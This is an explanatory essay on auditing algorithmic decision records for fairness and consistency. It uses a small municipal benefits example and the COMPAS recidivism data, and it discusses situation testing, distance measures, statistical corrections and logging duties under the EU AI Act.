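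A program with a fixed cut-off gives every applicant a chance of either 0 or 1, so two applicants with different outcomes meet the condition only if the distance between them is at least 1. The municipality's rule grants case 3, with a need score of 5 and an income of 15, and refuses case 7, with a need score of 4 and an income of 16. Most people would call these applicants similar, so the rule breaks the condition even when the software applies the rule perfectly. A system can meet the condition trivially by giving everyone the same chance. Dwork and colleagues therefore use the condition as a constraint, and look for the system that best serves the operator's purpose among those that meet it.

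Dwork and colleagues would rather require that similar people be treated similarly than compare the approval rates of groups, because equal rates can hide blatant unfairness to individuals. They prove that their condition guarantees equal rates for two groups if and only if the groups as a whole lie close together under the chosen measure of distance between people.

A decision record holds one outcome per applicant and no probabilities, so an auditor can't check the condition directly. She can compare each outcome with the average outcome of the most similar cases. Zemel and colleagues (2013) introduced a score of this kind in *Learning Fair Representations*:

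$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,y_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in kNN(i)} y_j\right|$$

The outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a grant and 0 for a refusal, and $kNN(i)$ is the set of the $k$ cases nearest to case $i$. This nearest-neighbour consistency score is unrelated to the consistency percentage, which counts a fortiori conflicts. The next table shows the score applied to the municipality's cases, with two neighbours per case. Distance is the sum of the absolute differences in need and income.

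| Case | Outcome | Nearest two cases | Share of them granted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | granted | 5, 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | granted | 5, and 1 or 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | granted | 4, 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | refused | 3, 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | refused | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | granted | 1, 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | refused | 3, 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | refused | 4, 7 | 0 | 0 |

The average gap is 0.56, so the score is 0.44. If the software had granted case 5, all eight decisions would have followed the stated rule, but the score would have risen only to 0.75. Cases 3, 4 and 7 lie on different sides of the cut-off, so comparing them with one another will always lower the score. The score is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a system on the same applicants than for grading one system. It also doesn't include district, so it can't be used to tell whether the inconsistency is concentrated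 in one group.

### Searching a record for discriminatory rules

The first methods for finding such groups in decision records used rules instead of neighbours. In *Discrimination aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied classification rules that a computer can extract from past decisions, such as "if the applicant is black and wants a loan for a new car, refuse credit". This rule combines a protected group, black applicants, with a context, loans for new cars. For each context, the auditor compares the protected group's refusal rate $p_1$ with everyone else's rate $p_2$. In *Discrimination discovery in scientific project evaluation*, Romei, Ruggieri and Turini list four ways to express the comparison. If the whole municipality is the context and the southern applicants are the protected group, $p_1$ is 3/4 and $p_2$ is 1/4.

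| Measure | Formula | South against North |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | $p_1 - p_2$ | 50 points |
| Risk ratio | $p_1 / p_2$ | 3 |
| Relative chance | $(1-p_1)/(1-p_2)$ | 1/3 |
| Odds ratio | $p_1(1-p_2)\,/\,p_2(1-p_1)$ | 9 |

The search has an advantage over a single regression because it covers many small contexts. Discrimination by one bank branch against a local minority may not show up in the figures for the whole bank. Romei and colleagues also cite a study of Dutch research grants in which success rates across disciplines ranged from 26 to 84 per cent for women and from 46 to 76 per cent for men.

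Pedreschi and colleagues showed that deleting the protected attribute from the data does not prevent discrimination if other background knowledge can restore it. This is how redlining works, and the same reasoning helps an auditor whose record omits ethnicity. Suppose another source shows that three of the four southern applicants belong to an ethnic minority. The software granted only one southern application, so it must have refused at least two of those three people. In general,

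$$P(\text{refused} \mid \text{minority, South}) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{1 - P(\text{refused} \mid \text{South})}{P(\text{minority} \mid \text{South})}$$

which here gives 1 − 0.25/0.75, or two thirds. The bound becomes useless when the minority is a small part of the district.

A rule search finds far too many rules because it mixes people with very different claims, as the raw refusal rates of the two districts do. In *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009), Pedreschi and colleagues added tests of statistical significance, but a significant difference may still have a lawful explanation. Either someone has to sift the rules by hand, or the method has to compare people with similar claims from the start.

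### Situation testing

Investigators of discrimination have long compared decisions about similar people by sending out pairs of testers, such as a black and a white applicant for the same job, selected and trained to appear equally qualified. A significant difference in how employers respond is prima facie evidence of discrimination, meaning it proves the claim unless the employer rebuts it.

Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011) adapted this procedure, called situation testing, to past decisions. They look for testers among the people already in the record:

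1. Choose the protected group and the features that may lawfully affect the decision, and define a distance on those features.
2. Take a member of the protected group whom the system refused.
3. Find the $k$ nearest other members of the same group and the $k$ nearest people outside it.
4. Subtract the refusal rate of the outside neighbours from that of the inside neighbours.
5. If the difference reaches a chosen threshold, label the person as a possible victim of discrimination.
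6. After testing everyone, train a simple model to describe which kinds of people received the label.

For case 5, with two neighbours per district and the same distance as before, the calculation is short.

| Neighbour | District | Distance from case 5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 1 + 1 = 2 | granted |
| 2 | North | 1 + 1 = 2 | granted |
| 6 | South | 2 + 2 = 4 | granted |
| 7 | South | 3 + 5 = 8 | refused |

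The refusal rate is 50 per cent among the southern neighbours and zero among the northern ones, a difference of 50 percentage points. This difference identifies the right case, but for a doubtful reason. The calculation excludes the applicant's own refusal, so the whole difference comes from case 7, which the software was right to refuse and which is not very similar to case 5.

The other two southern refusals followed the stated rule, but they also get a difference of 50 points when each is compared with two neighbours. In a record this sparse, the result depends heavily on the number of neighbours used.

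| Case | 1 neighbour per district | 2 neighbours | 3 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 points | 50 points | 67 points |
| 7 | 100 points | 50 points | 33 points |
| 8 | 0 points | 50 points | 33 points |

With one neighbour, the test flags only case 7, a correct refusal, and misses the mistake in case 5. With three, it ranks case 5 first, but it then uses all the other applicants in the South. With two, the differences for cases 7 and 8 would both fall to zero if the software had granted case 5. A single wrong decision can therefore make correct decisions near it look suspicious, and an auditor should repeat the test after correcting the clearest error.

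Romei and colleagues applied situation testing to people's decisions on 3,790 applications to an Italian call for research proposals, to find out whether women had been at a disadvantage. Earlier evidence was mixed. In Sweden, a regression on medical fellowship applications from 1995 found that a woman needed to be 2.5 times as productive as the average man to get the same score, but a later study of 2004 applications to the same council found a small advantage for women. Romei and colleagues used the labels from situation testing to find combinations of characteristics that might mark out women at a disadvantage, then tested these with logistic regression. They discuss four contexts of possible discrimination. Using the neighbours to suggest hypotheses seems sensible, since the method produces so many false leads in the small example.

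### Counterfactual situation testing

Ordinary situation testing compares a woman with men who have the same income, qualifications and so on. Some legal scholars object that this ignores how discrimination may already have affected those characteristics. If employers have kept women out of well-paid jobs, a woman with a given salary may have had to do more to earn it than a man with the same salary.

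Two methods use assumptions about cause and effect to choose better comparisons. Zhang, Wu and Wu, in *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, keep the basic procedure but base the search for similar people on causal inference. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, change the person around whom they look for outside neighbours. They first need a causal model, a set of equations for how gender affects the other features. They then proceed in three steps for each woman:

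1. Infer from her data the part of her salary and bank balance that the model does not attribute to gender.
2. Set gender to male in the equations.
3. Recalculate her salary and balance.

The result is an imaginary man, her counterfactual. The inside group is still the women nearest to her, but the outside group is now the men nearest to her counterfactual. In the paper's example, a woman earning $35,000 becomes a man earning $50,796, with roughly double the balance. The method counts only these neighbours' recorded outcomes, so a records-only auditor could use it if they had a causal model they trusted.

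Alvarez and Ruggieri tested the method on 5,000 artificial loan applicants. They had lowered the salaries and balances of the 1,712 women in the group, and the lending program used only salary and balance. With 15 neighbours per group, ordinary situation testing flagged 55 women, and the counterfactual version flagged 288, including all 55.

The two methods disagree about the other 233 women because they define equal treatment differently. On average, the program refused 92 per cent of the women in the inside groups and 99 per cent of men with similar finances, so it did not favour men over women in the same position. It refused only 5 per cent of men similar to the counterfactuals, who earned about $11,000 more. The 233 cases count as discrimination if a lender should make up for unequal pay, but not if it need only apply one standard to everybody.

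The second dataset describes 21,790 real applicants to US law schools. Alvarez and Ruggieri invented an admissions rule based on university grades and a test score, with a cut-off that about 2 per cent of applicants reached. The counterfactual version raised the number of applicants flagged for race from 33 to 256, but the number flagged for gender only from 77 to 78.

The researchers also examined people who belong to two protected groups. EU law recognises multiple discrimination, in which, for example, a non-white woman is disadvantaged separately as a woman and as a non-white person. Only 8 women met this standard. When the researchers compared non-white women with everyone else, they flagged 130. A complaint about the combination could therefore fail under a test that considers race and gender separately.

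All these numbers depend on the causal model. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that no model can be proved correct, and present it as a view on which experts and the people affected can agree. Suppose instead that assessors in the municipality's South score need two points too low. The applicant in case 7 would then have had a need score of 6 in the North, and her nearest cases there would be 2 and 3 instead of 3 and 4. The applicants in cases 2 and 3 both received the subsidy, so the difference for case 7 would double to 100 points, even though her income would still have been above the limit.

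### Who decides what counts as similar

The causal model makes one assumption explicit, but any distance measure already contains a judgement about which differences between people matter. *Fairness Through Awareness* left the choice of measure open, and *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) raises the question of what it means to be similar. The objection is that choosing a measure answers that question in advance, and with it most of what the audit was supposed to find out.

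Alvarez and Ruggieri use a distance from Luong and colleagues that divides each numerical difference by the feature's range, counts any mismatch in a category as 1, and averages the results. For case 5 it selects the same four neighbours as the simpler sum. It is less neutral than it looks, because it treats a difference in occupation as equal to the whole gap between the lowest and highest incomes in the record. One very rich applicant would also widen the income range so much that income hardly affected the distances between the other applicants.

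An operator can exploit this freedom. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that the principle compares only similar people, so it does not protect people who are far apart under the chosen distance. If the municipality gave district a large weight, every northern applicant would be far from case 5, and Dwork and colleagues' condition would allow the refusal.

Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the distance is among the hardest parts of their approach. They reply that institutions already use such measures without saying so, for example in credit scores and college admissions, and that publishing them would be an improvement. They expect a regulator to impose the distance or a civil rights organisation to propose one, with continual public revision. Someone must still make the judgement, but it is no longer the operator, and others can dispute it. This seems to me the best of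 the replies, though a regulator would have to set a separate distance for every kind of decision.

Other replies try to derive the distance from another source. Ilvento proposes a human arbiter, whose judgements help define who is similar. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that writing down a complete distance may be infeasible for a large population, and that a sample of comparisons can never guarantee fairness for every pair. It proposes a weaker guarantee that a sample can support. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes work by Lenders and Calders, who use an algorithm to learn the weight of each feature from data. But if those data are the disputed decisions, the weights, like dimension orders, may reproduce the preferences that the auditor wants to examine.

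A poorly chosen distance measure can make fair decisions look unfair. RBC Borealis, the AI research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada, built artificial datasets in which it knew how much each decision discriminated. A similarity test that used ordinary straight-line distance gave high unfairness scores to both unfair and fair decisions, because it reacted to any model whose output changes steeply. The institute's own test first trains a second model to predict group membership, then checks whether the audited system responds to the same changes in the features. It gave every fair decision a score of zero. This test requires access to the system's internal calculations, and its scores can't be confirmed on real data because nobody knows how much each decision actually discriminated.

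The municipality's auditor has a stated rule, so she could call two applicants similar whenever the rule gives them the same result. Cases 7 and 8 would then have only refused applicants as counterparts, and the test would no longer wrongly flag them. It would flag case 5 as the one refusal among five entitled applicants. But she would have found the same thing by applying the rule to each row. Comparing neighbours is most useful when no precise rule exists, but that is also when the choice of distance is hardest to justify. She can then repeat the test with several defensible distances and first investigate the cases that all of them flag.

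### Few neighbours, ties and thousands of tests

Even with a good distance measure, the record may contain too few close neighbours. An auditor can set a maximum distance and leave a case untested if too few people fall within it. With a maximum of 4, case 5 would keep both northern neighbours but only one southern neighbour, case 6. This problem affects minorities most because they have fewer members to compare. Increasing $k$ brings in people who are less alike, and the result approaches the raw difference between the groups.

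An auditor also needs a rule for ties. Cases 3 and 7 are equally far from case 4 and had opposite outcomes. If the audit compares each case with only one neighbour, the consistency score for case 4 will depend on which of the two the software happened to list first. The auditor can avoid this by including every tied case or averaging over the possible choices.

To judge whether a difference might be due to chance, Alvarez and Ruggieri calculate a lower limit for it:

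$$(p_1 - p_2) - z\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{k}}$$

For a 5 per cent significance level, $z$ is 1.645. In case 5 the limit is −8 percentage points, so the difference of 50 points is not significant. The formula fails with very small groups. With one neighbour per district, case 7 has a difference of 100 points and a margin of error of zero, which would make a correct refusal look like certain discrimination. An exact test avoids this mistake. With two neighbours per district, even two refusals in one district and two grants in the other would arise by chance one time in six.

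An auditor who tests thousands of people will find some significant differences by chance. If each of the 1,712 tests on the artificial loan data had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, she should expect about 86 false alarms. Ordinary situation testing with 15 neighbours found 44 significant cases, fewer than that, so the count alone is little evidence of discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri tighten the significance level when they test several protected attributes, but they don't adjust it for the number of people they test.

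The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 1,712 women the level becomes about 0.00003, and under an exact test nobody could reach it with fewer than nine neighbours on each side. A less severe method, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

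$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

and flags every case up to that point, where $q$ is the share of false alarms she will accept. The basic guarantee assumes independent tests, and people with shared neighbours do not provide them. She can also follow Romei and colleagues in testing a few contexts instead of every person, but she should search for the contexts in one half of the record and test them in the other.

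Imperfect matching causes errors that no correction for chance can remove. The artificial lending program approved an applicant when salary plus five times the balance exceeded $225,000, regardless of gender. For the 55 women whom ordinary situation testing flagged, the female neighbours averaged about $224,800 on this scale and the male neighbours about $227,900, based on the published averages. The cut-off fell between the two averages because the men were slightly richer. An auditor who can run the system should therefore replay each flagged case with only the protected attribute changed, if the system receives that attribute. If it doesn't, the auditor should check how far the two groups of neighbours differ on the features the system does receive.

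### The same comparison with human decision-makers

An auditor of human decision-makers can avoid choosing a distance by giving several people the same case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call this a noise audit in their book *Noise*. At one insurance company, underwriters independently set premiums for the same customers. Executives had expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the median difference was 55 per cent of the average of the two premiums, so one might set a premium of $9,500 and the other $16,700. The audit could not show which premium was right or detect a prejudice that all the underwriters shared. A program that always gives the same answer to the same case would pass such an audit even if its answers were unfair.

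Some institutions try to reduce disagreement by showing people similar past cases. Courts in parts of China, for example, use software that warns judges when a draft judgment departs from earlier ones. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a related idea with 95 participants, who moderated Reddit comments or rated how toxic social media posts were. Software retrieved past cases with similar wording, and the participants marked which of them were real precedents. The software only proposes counterparts and a person decides whether the differences matter, which is another way to handle the problem of distance.

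In four of the five groups, decisions based on the chosen precedents were 16 to 23 percentage points more accurate than decisions based on written guidelines. Accuracy meant agreement with the judgments the researchers had observed in each group. The improvement was significant when the precedents determined the outcome, but not when participants reviewed the same cases and then decided freely. This suggests that a warning a judge is free to ignore could have little effect.

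Requiring decisions to follow similar past cases also means repeating earlier mistakes. If a southern applicant with a need score of 7 and an income of 12 now applied to the municipality, the two nearest cases would be 2 and 5, which are equally distant and had opposite outcomes.

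## What the record leaves out, and what that did to audits of COMPAS

All the calculations on the municipality's table depend on the table listing every input the software received and every decision it made. Outside auditors seldom get such a complete record. Since 2016, researchers have drawn conclusions about COMPAS, the program that scores how likely US defendants are to offend again, from a file that lacks most of the answers used to calculate the scores. Some of their findings reflect gaps in the file more than the program's behavior.

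### How ProPublica built its dataset

Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS in 1998. The program gives each defendant three main scores, for the risk of missing a court date, of committing any new crime and of committing a violent one. ProPublica used a public records request to get the 2013 and 2014 scores for Broward County, Florida. The records it received did not include the profiles of drug use, family, work and education that the scores depend on. ProPublica then compiled each person's criminal history itself, matching records by name and date of birth, as van Woerkom and colleagues recount in their analysis of the program. The resulting dataset covers about 11,000 people.

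Some features are therefore missing from the file, and others may differ from what county staff entered into the program. For example, matching by name can miss an arrest that the police filed under another spelling. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a paper by Bao and colleagues, describes criminal justice data in general as the product of noisy measurements, individual judgements and local context.

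The number of missing inputs is in dispute. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, write that COMPAS is based on 137 variables from a questionnaire. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* rejects that figure, which had also appeared in a journal article, and says that most of the 137 items describe a person's needs and are not used in the risk scores. Rudin and colleagues used the company's documentation to work out which items are used in each score, added probation data from the county clerk, and counted the items they could calculate.

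| Group of items | Items available | Score that uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | general |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | violent |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | violent |
| Work and education | 0 of 12 | both |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | general |

They had 4 of the 26 items used in the general score and 11 of the 26 used in the violent score. They also had the defendant's age and age at first arrest, which both scores use.

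### Why the risk scores looked inconsistent

Van Woerkom and colleagues tested whether the scores are consistent with their own precedents. Since a score can take more than two values, a precedent limits later scores rather than forcing a yes or no. In their example, a woman of 30 with one earlier offence scores 5 out of 10, and a man of 20 with four earlier offences scores 8. A woman of 25 with two earlier offences should score between 5 and 8, because on every feature she is at least as risky as the first person and no riskier than the second.

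The researchers applied this test to 11,671 assessments with five features: age, age at first arrest, sex, number of earlier offences and whether the person had a partner. They tried three ways of choosing the dimension orders, and three formats for each of the three scores. Consistency ranged from 0% to 14% across the 27 combinations.

This is surprising, because the company's manual describes the violent score as a weighted sum:

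$$-w_1\,\text{age} - w_2\,\text{age at first arrest} + w_3\,\text{violence} + w_4\,\text{work and education} + w_5\,\text{noncompliance}$$

Decisions based on a weighted sum can't conflict with each other. If one defendant is at least as risky as another on every feature, each term of his sum is at least as large, and so is the total. Van Woerkom proves that decisions are 100 per cent consistent for a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression, in a 2025 paper for the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law that became part of his thesis. An auditor with every input and the right dimension orders could therefore use a single conflict to refute an operator's claim that it uses such a model.

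Nobody outside the company has every input. Van Woerkom repeated the test with the fuller data from Rudin and colleagues, and all three scores in their original format had a consistency of 0 per cent. He thinks missing inputs are the most likely cause. He considers wrong dimension orders unlikely, since most of the features describe criminal history and plainly count towards higher risk. Suppose the woman of 25 had scored 4, which conflicts with the 5 of the woman of 30. If the older woman had a serious drug problem and the younger one a mild one, adding drug use to the comparison would remove the conflict.

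The figure of 0 per cent may also make the contradictions look larger than they are. COMPAS first calculates a raw score, such as 0.11, on a scale with no natural unit. Two defendants who match on every recorded feature but answered questions about work differently will usually have slightly different raw scores, and even a difference of 0.01 counts as a contradiction. An auditor of numerical scores should report the size of the contradictions as well as the number of cases they involve.

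### The supervision levels and the missing norm group

COMPAS also recommends how closely to supervise a defendant, on a scale from 1 to 4. It bases this recommendation mainly on its own risk scores, which are in the file, so missing answers about drugs or work should matter much less. Van Woerkom and colleagues found a consistency of 84 per cent when they used the raw scores as features and 100 per cent when they used decile scores.

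A decile score places a raw score within a reference population, called a norm group. A decile of 7 means that the raw score is above the lowest 60 per cent of the group and below the highest 30 per cent. The conversion merges neighbouring raw scores but should never swap their order. Any conflict between two defendants on raw scores should therefore remain on decile scores, and merging may add new conflicts, so the percentage can stay the same or fall but can't rise. When the researchers grouped the scores further, into low, medium and high, it fell to 72 per cent, as expected.

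They traced the rise to pairs like these two men from the file, with decile scores in brackets.

| | Missing court | Any new crime | Violent crime | Supervision level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man A | 21 (3) | 0.14 (7) | −0.95 (9) | 3 |
| Man B | 19 (3) | 0.11 (8) | −1.21 (8) | 4 |

Man B has the lower raw score in every column but got the stricter recommendation, so the two cases conflict on raw scores. They don't conflict on decile scores, because his raw score of 0.11 became an 8 while the other man's 0.14 became a 7, which a single conversion table could not have produced.

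In 2024 the researchers called this an error in ProPublica's dataset. They thought it unlikely that the company had used separate norm groups, since the two men, aged 23 and 31, were not very different in age. Van Woerkom revised that reading in his thesis. He treated each assessment as a point and drew a line between any two that could not have come from the same conversion table. He then had a computer colour the points so that no line joined two of the same colour. Each colour stood for one table. The scores for any new crime and for missing court each needed three colours, and the violent score needed one.

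Two of the three groups for the any-new-crime score were more than 99.5 per cent male, although the procedure had no information about sex. Van Woerkom concludes that the company probably used separate norm groups for men. Sex can't be the whole explanation, because both people in the table are men. But the two male groups in his reconstruction have largely the same cut-points, shifted by one decile, so a raw score of 0.11 gives a 7 in one group and an 8 in the other.

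A manual for the version of COMPAS used in New York explains how that version sets supervision levels, and the Broward data match its description. Van Woerkom thinks this probably explains why the decile scores give the more consistent result. If so, the program applied its supervision rule without exception, and the conflicts on raw scores arose because people had been scored against different groups. Even so, Man B got a stricter recommendation than a man with higher raw scores. Whether that was justified depends on why the company compared the two men with different populations, and the file doesn't include the reason.

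One extra column naming the norm group would have shown all this at once. Without it, many studies, including ProPublica's original one, have compared decile scores that are on different scales. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias. But according to van Woerkom and colleagues, neither Flores's team nor the company noticed the conversion problem.

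### Reoffending is an event, not a decision

Van Woerkom and colleagues found a consistency of 8 per cent for actual reoffending, based on 5,873 cases from ProPublica's file and defined as a new offence within two years. Two people account for much of the conflict. A 23-year-old man with eleven earlier offences did not reoffend, and a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences did. Her case alone conflicts with those of 2,296 of the 2,859 people who did not reoffend.

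The researchers then reduced the data to age and number of earlier offences, leaving 1,342 distinct cases, of which 4 per cent were consistent. To see what a decision-maker would have produced, they replaced the real outcomes with the predictions of a short rule that other researchers had extracted from the same data, and consistency rose to 100 per cent. The rule predicts a new offence for anyone aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

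After the relabelling, the 1,342 cases shrank to 907 because each combination of age and earlier offences now had only one outcome. So in the real data, 435 of these combinations must have included both someone who reoffended and someone who did not. No choice of dimension orders could have made those cases consistent.

If a 49-year-old woman without a criminal record commits a crime and a younger person with a long record does not, nobody has made inconsistent decisions. The 8 per cent is therefore not evidence that COMPAS or a judge treated anyone unequally. Before running a consistency check, an auditor should make sure that the outcome column records decisions made by a person or a program.

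### Reconstructing how COMPAS uses age

Rudin and colleagues looked for a way to study one input even though many others were missing. A regression can't do this reliably because of omitted-variable bias, so they used the lowest scores instead:

1. Assume, as the company's documentation describes, that the raw score adds up a separate contribution from each input.
2. Assume also that every input except age and age at first arrest can only raise the score or leave it unchanged.
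3. At each age, find the people with the lowest raw scores. If their other answers carry no risk, their scores show the contribution of age alone.
4. Plot these lowest scores against age. If the program multiplies age by a fixed weight, they lie on a straight line.

The lowest COMPAS general scores fell by 0.056 per year of age up to 33, by 0.032 until 50 and by 0.021 after that. The violent score fell by 0.205 per year of age up to about 22, but by 0.025 after 48. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS probably doesn't use age in the way its documentation states.

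The method works only if, at most ages, the data include someone who gave the least risky answer to every question. Rudin and colleagues found such people for the items they could check, but they had no data on work, education or substance abuse. If hardly anyone over 60 in the file had a job, for instance, unemployment would raise the lowest scores at those ages, and the curve would flatten because of unemployment rather than age. Each curve also depends on only about 100 people.

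The company disputed the finding and repeated that its scores come from logistic regression. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered its representatives in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. According to van Woerkom's thesis, the researchers suggested that the program might transform age before passing it to the regression, in which case both sides could be right. Such a transformation would still not explain the conflicts among the risk scores, because the reconstructed age curve falls at every age, so a younger person would never score lower than an older one who is otherwise the same.

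ProPublica fitted a regression with a straight-line effect for age and found that Black defendants got higher scores than comparable white ones. Age and race are correlated in the file, so if a regression gets the shape of age's effect wrong, part of the error can show up as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the general score and tried to predict the rest from criminal history, with and without race. The typical error of their best method was 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

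This is reasonable evidence that the missing answers don't include a strong proxy for race, since such a proxy would have made race more useful for the prediction. But criminal history also predicted the remaining part of the score poorly, so a large part of the score probably comes from answers nobody outside the company has seen. One of the questions asks how hard the person finds it to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage.

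Answers that auditors can't see could explain a score that looks too high, but not one that looks too low, because under the documented formula those answers never lower a score. Rudin and colleagues found people with long or serious records who had the lowest possible score, including a man with cocaine trafficking and an aggravated battery in his history. They argue that staff must have entered something wrongly or left it out. With more than 100 questions per person, an error rate of 1 per cent would put about one wrong answer on the average form.

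Correcting such an error takes more than a record of the inputs. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner refused parole, found a mistake on his COMPAS form. Without the formula, he could not show that the mistake had affected his score, so he could not get the decision changed. A useful log would hold the values the program received and enough detail to recalculate the result.

### Outcomes known only for some people

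A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and a court finds out whether a defendant commits a crime on bail only if it releases him. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the record. A judge detains 40 of them because of how they behaved in court, and 12 of the 60 she releases commit a new crime. Nobody knows how many of the 40 would have done so, which means that if she had released all 100, anywhere from 12 to 52 would have offended. An auditor who assumes that the 40 posed the same 20 per cent risk as the 60 might conclude that the judge detained low-risk people for no reason, when she may have picked out the most dangerous defendants.

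The mistake is worse if the file records "no new crime" for people who had no opportunity to commit one, or whom nobody followed for long enough. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a related error in ProPublica's two-year data. ProPublica left out people it had followed for less than two years if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. This made the reoffending rate appear to be 45 per cent instead of about 36.

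The log should therefore give the dates on which observation began and ended, and a separate value for "unknown" outcomes. These fields stop an auditor from mistaking a missing outcome for a good one, but they can't supply the outcome. A lender can learn some of the missing outcomes by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, provided it logs which approvals were random and how likely each one was. A court can hardly release people at random, but if it assigns cases to judges at random, an auditor can focus on the most lenient judges, whose records have the fewest gaps.

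### Changes of version or policy

Suppose the municipality had required a need score of 8 until the end of March and lowered it to 5 in April. If the software decided case 5 in March and cases 2 and 3 in April, all eight decisions were correct under the rule in force at the time. The policy change then explains both the conflicts over case 5 and the influence that every method attributed to district.

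To prevent this error, each entry needs the version of the software and the version of the rule it applied. The software version should cover settings and conversion tables as well as the model, since a new norm group can change a COMPAS decile even if the formula stays the same. The entry also needs the date that determines which rule applies. For a benefit, this may be the application date rather than the decision date.

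The auditor can then check each version separately. But she can no longer compare cases decided by different versions, so if the operator releases a new version every week, she has very few pairs to check. If the operator has kept the old versions, she can replay the same cases through two of them and treat them as one wherever the outcomes are identical. If the log has dates but no versions, she can look for a date that falls between the two decisions in most conflicting pairs, with nearly all the refusals before it and the grants after it. Such a date suggests an unrecorded change, which the operator should be able to document.

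### Human overrides

Many records hold only the final decision, even if an official could overrule the software. Suppose the software grants 60 of 100 applications in both the North and the South, and officials then reject 15 of those granted in the South. An auditor who sees only the final approval rates, 60 and 45 per cent, will blame the software for a gap that the officials created. If the software instead grants 60 applications in the North and 45 in the South, and officials approve another 15 in the South, the final rates are equal. The auditor will then clear the software, even though it would disadvantage southern applicants if officials stopped correcting it.

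The log needs to record the software's output and the final decision in separate fields, with the official's identity, the time and the reason for any change. It should also record whether the official saw the output before forming a view, because her agreement is weaker confirmation of a recommendation if she had already read it.

COMPAS provides for overrides of this kind in its supervision level 3, which means "medium with override consideration". ProPublica's file contains the levels COMPAS recommended, so the 100 per cent consistency of those levels describes the program, not how Broward County went on to supervise people.

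### Deleted logs and the duty to keep them

Deleting entries can make a system look more consistent than it was. Removing case 5, for example, raises the municipality's consistency from 62.5% to 100%. Even random deletion hides conflicts quickly, because an auditor needs both cases in a pair to see that they conflict. If the operator deletes half of all entries at random, only about a quarter of the conflicting pairs remain. Selective deletion can also make the software look worse. If an operator keeps only the files of people who appealed, the record will be full of disputed refusals, and an auditor will overestimate how often the software makes mistakes.

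If cases are numbered consecutively, gaps in the numbers show that entries are missing. For each deleted case, the operator should keep an entry with the case number, the deletion date and the reason. If the law allows, the entry should also include the outcome and the version, so the auditor can check whether the deleted cases differed from the rest.

The EU's AI Act will require many operators to keep logs. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider of a system and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. High-risk uses include decisions on public benefits, credit scoring of individuals, recruitment and some assessments of the risk of reoffending.

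These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation.

Even then, the Act won't guarantee an auditor a usable decision record. Article 12 mainly describes the purposes that logs must serve, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation. It prescribes particular fields only for remote biometric identification, including the times of each use and the people who verified the result. A benefits office might comply without storing every input and outcome in a form an auditor can compare. Six months is also short, since an auditor who starts a year after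 a refusal may find no log of it. Software that only executes human-written rules may not count as AI under the Act, so the municipality would first have to establish whether the Act covers its program.

Data protection law limits how long operators may store personal data, so they can't solve the problem by keeping everything indefinitely. A public body that wants its system audited every year should set a retention period that covers the audit and any appeals, and should list the necessary fields in its contract with the supplier.

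### Checking that the records are genuine

An operator may supply records that misrepresent the system it uses. An auditor with access to the system can check by rerunning a random sample of the recorded cases, each on the version of the system that decided it. If 1 per cent of the entries are false, about 300 reruns give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If 5 per cent are false, 59 give the same chance. The auditor must choose the cases herself, after the operator has handed over the records. Otherwise, the operator could prepare the sample in advance.

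Replay can't reveal decisions that the operator left out. To find those, the auditor has to collect decision letters from applicants and look for each one in the record. The same numbers apply to the share of decisions left out, provided the letters are a random sample. Letters from volunteers or advice centres are still useful, because a single genuine letter without a matching entry proves that the record is incomplete.

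The record is harder to change later if an independent body holds a copy. The software sends a copy of each entry to a court, regulator or archive at the moment of the decision, and the operator cannot edit that copy. Whoever holds the copies then has sensitive data about everyone who applied, which creates a new security risk. The operator can reduce this risk by encrypting the entries and giving the key to another body, which releases it only for an audit.

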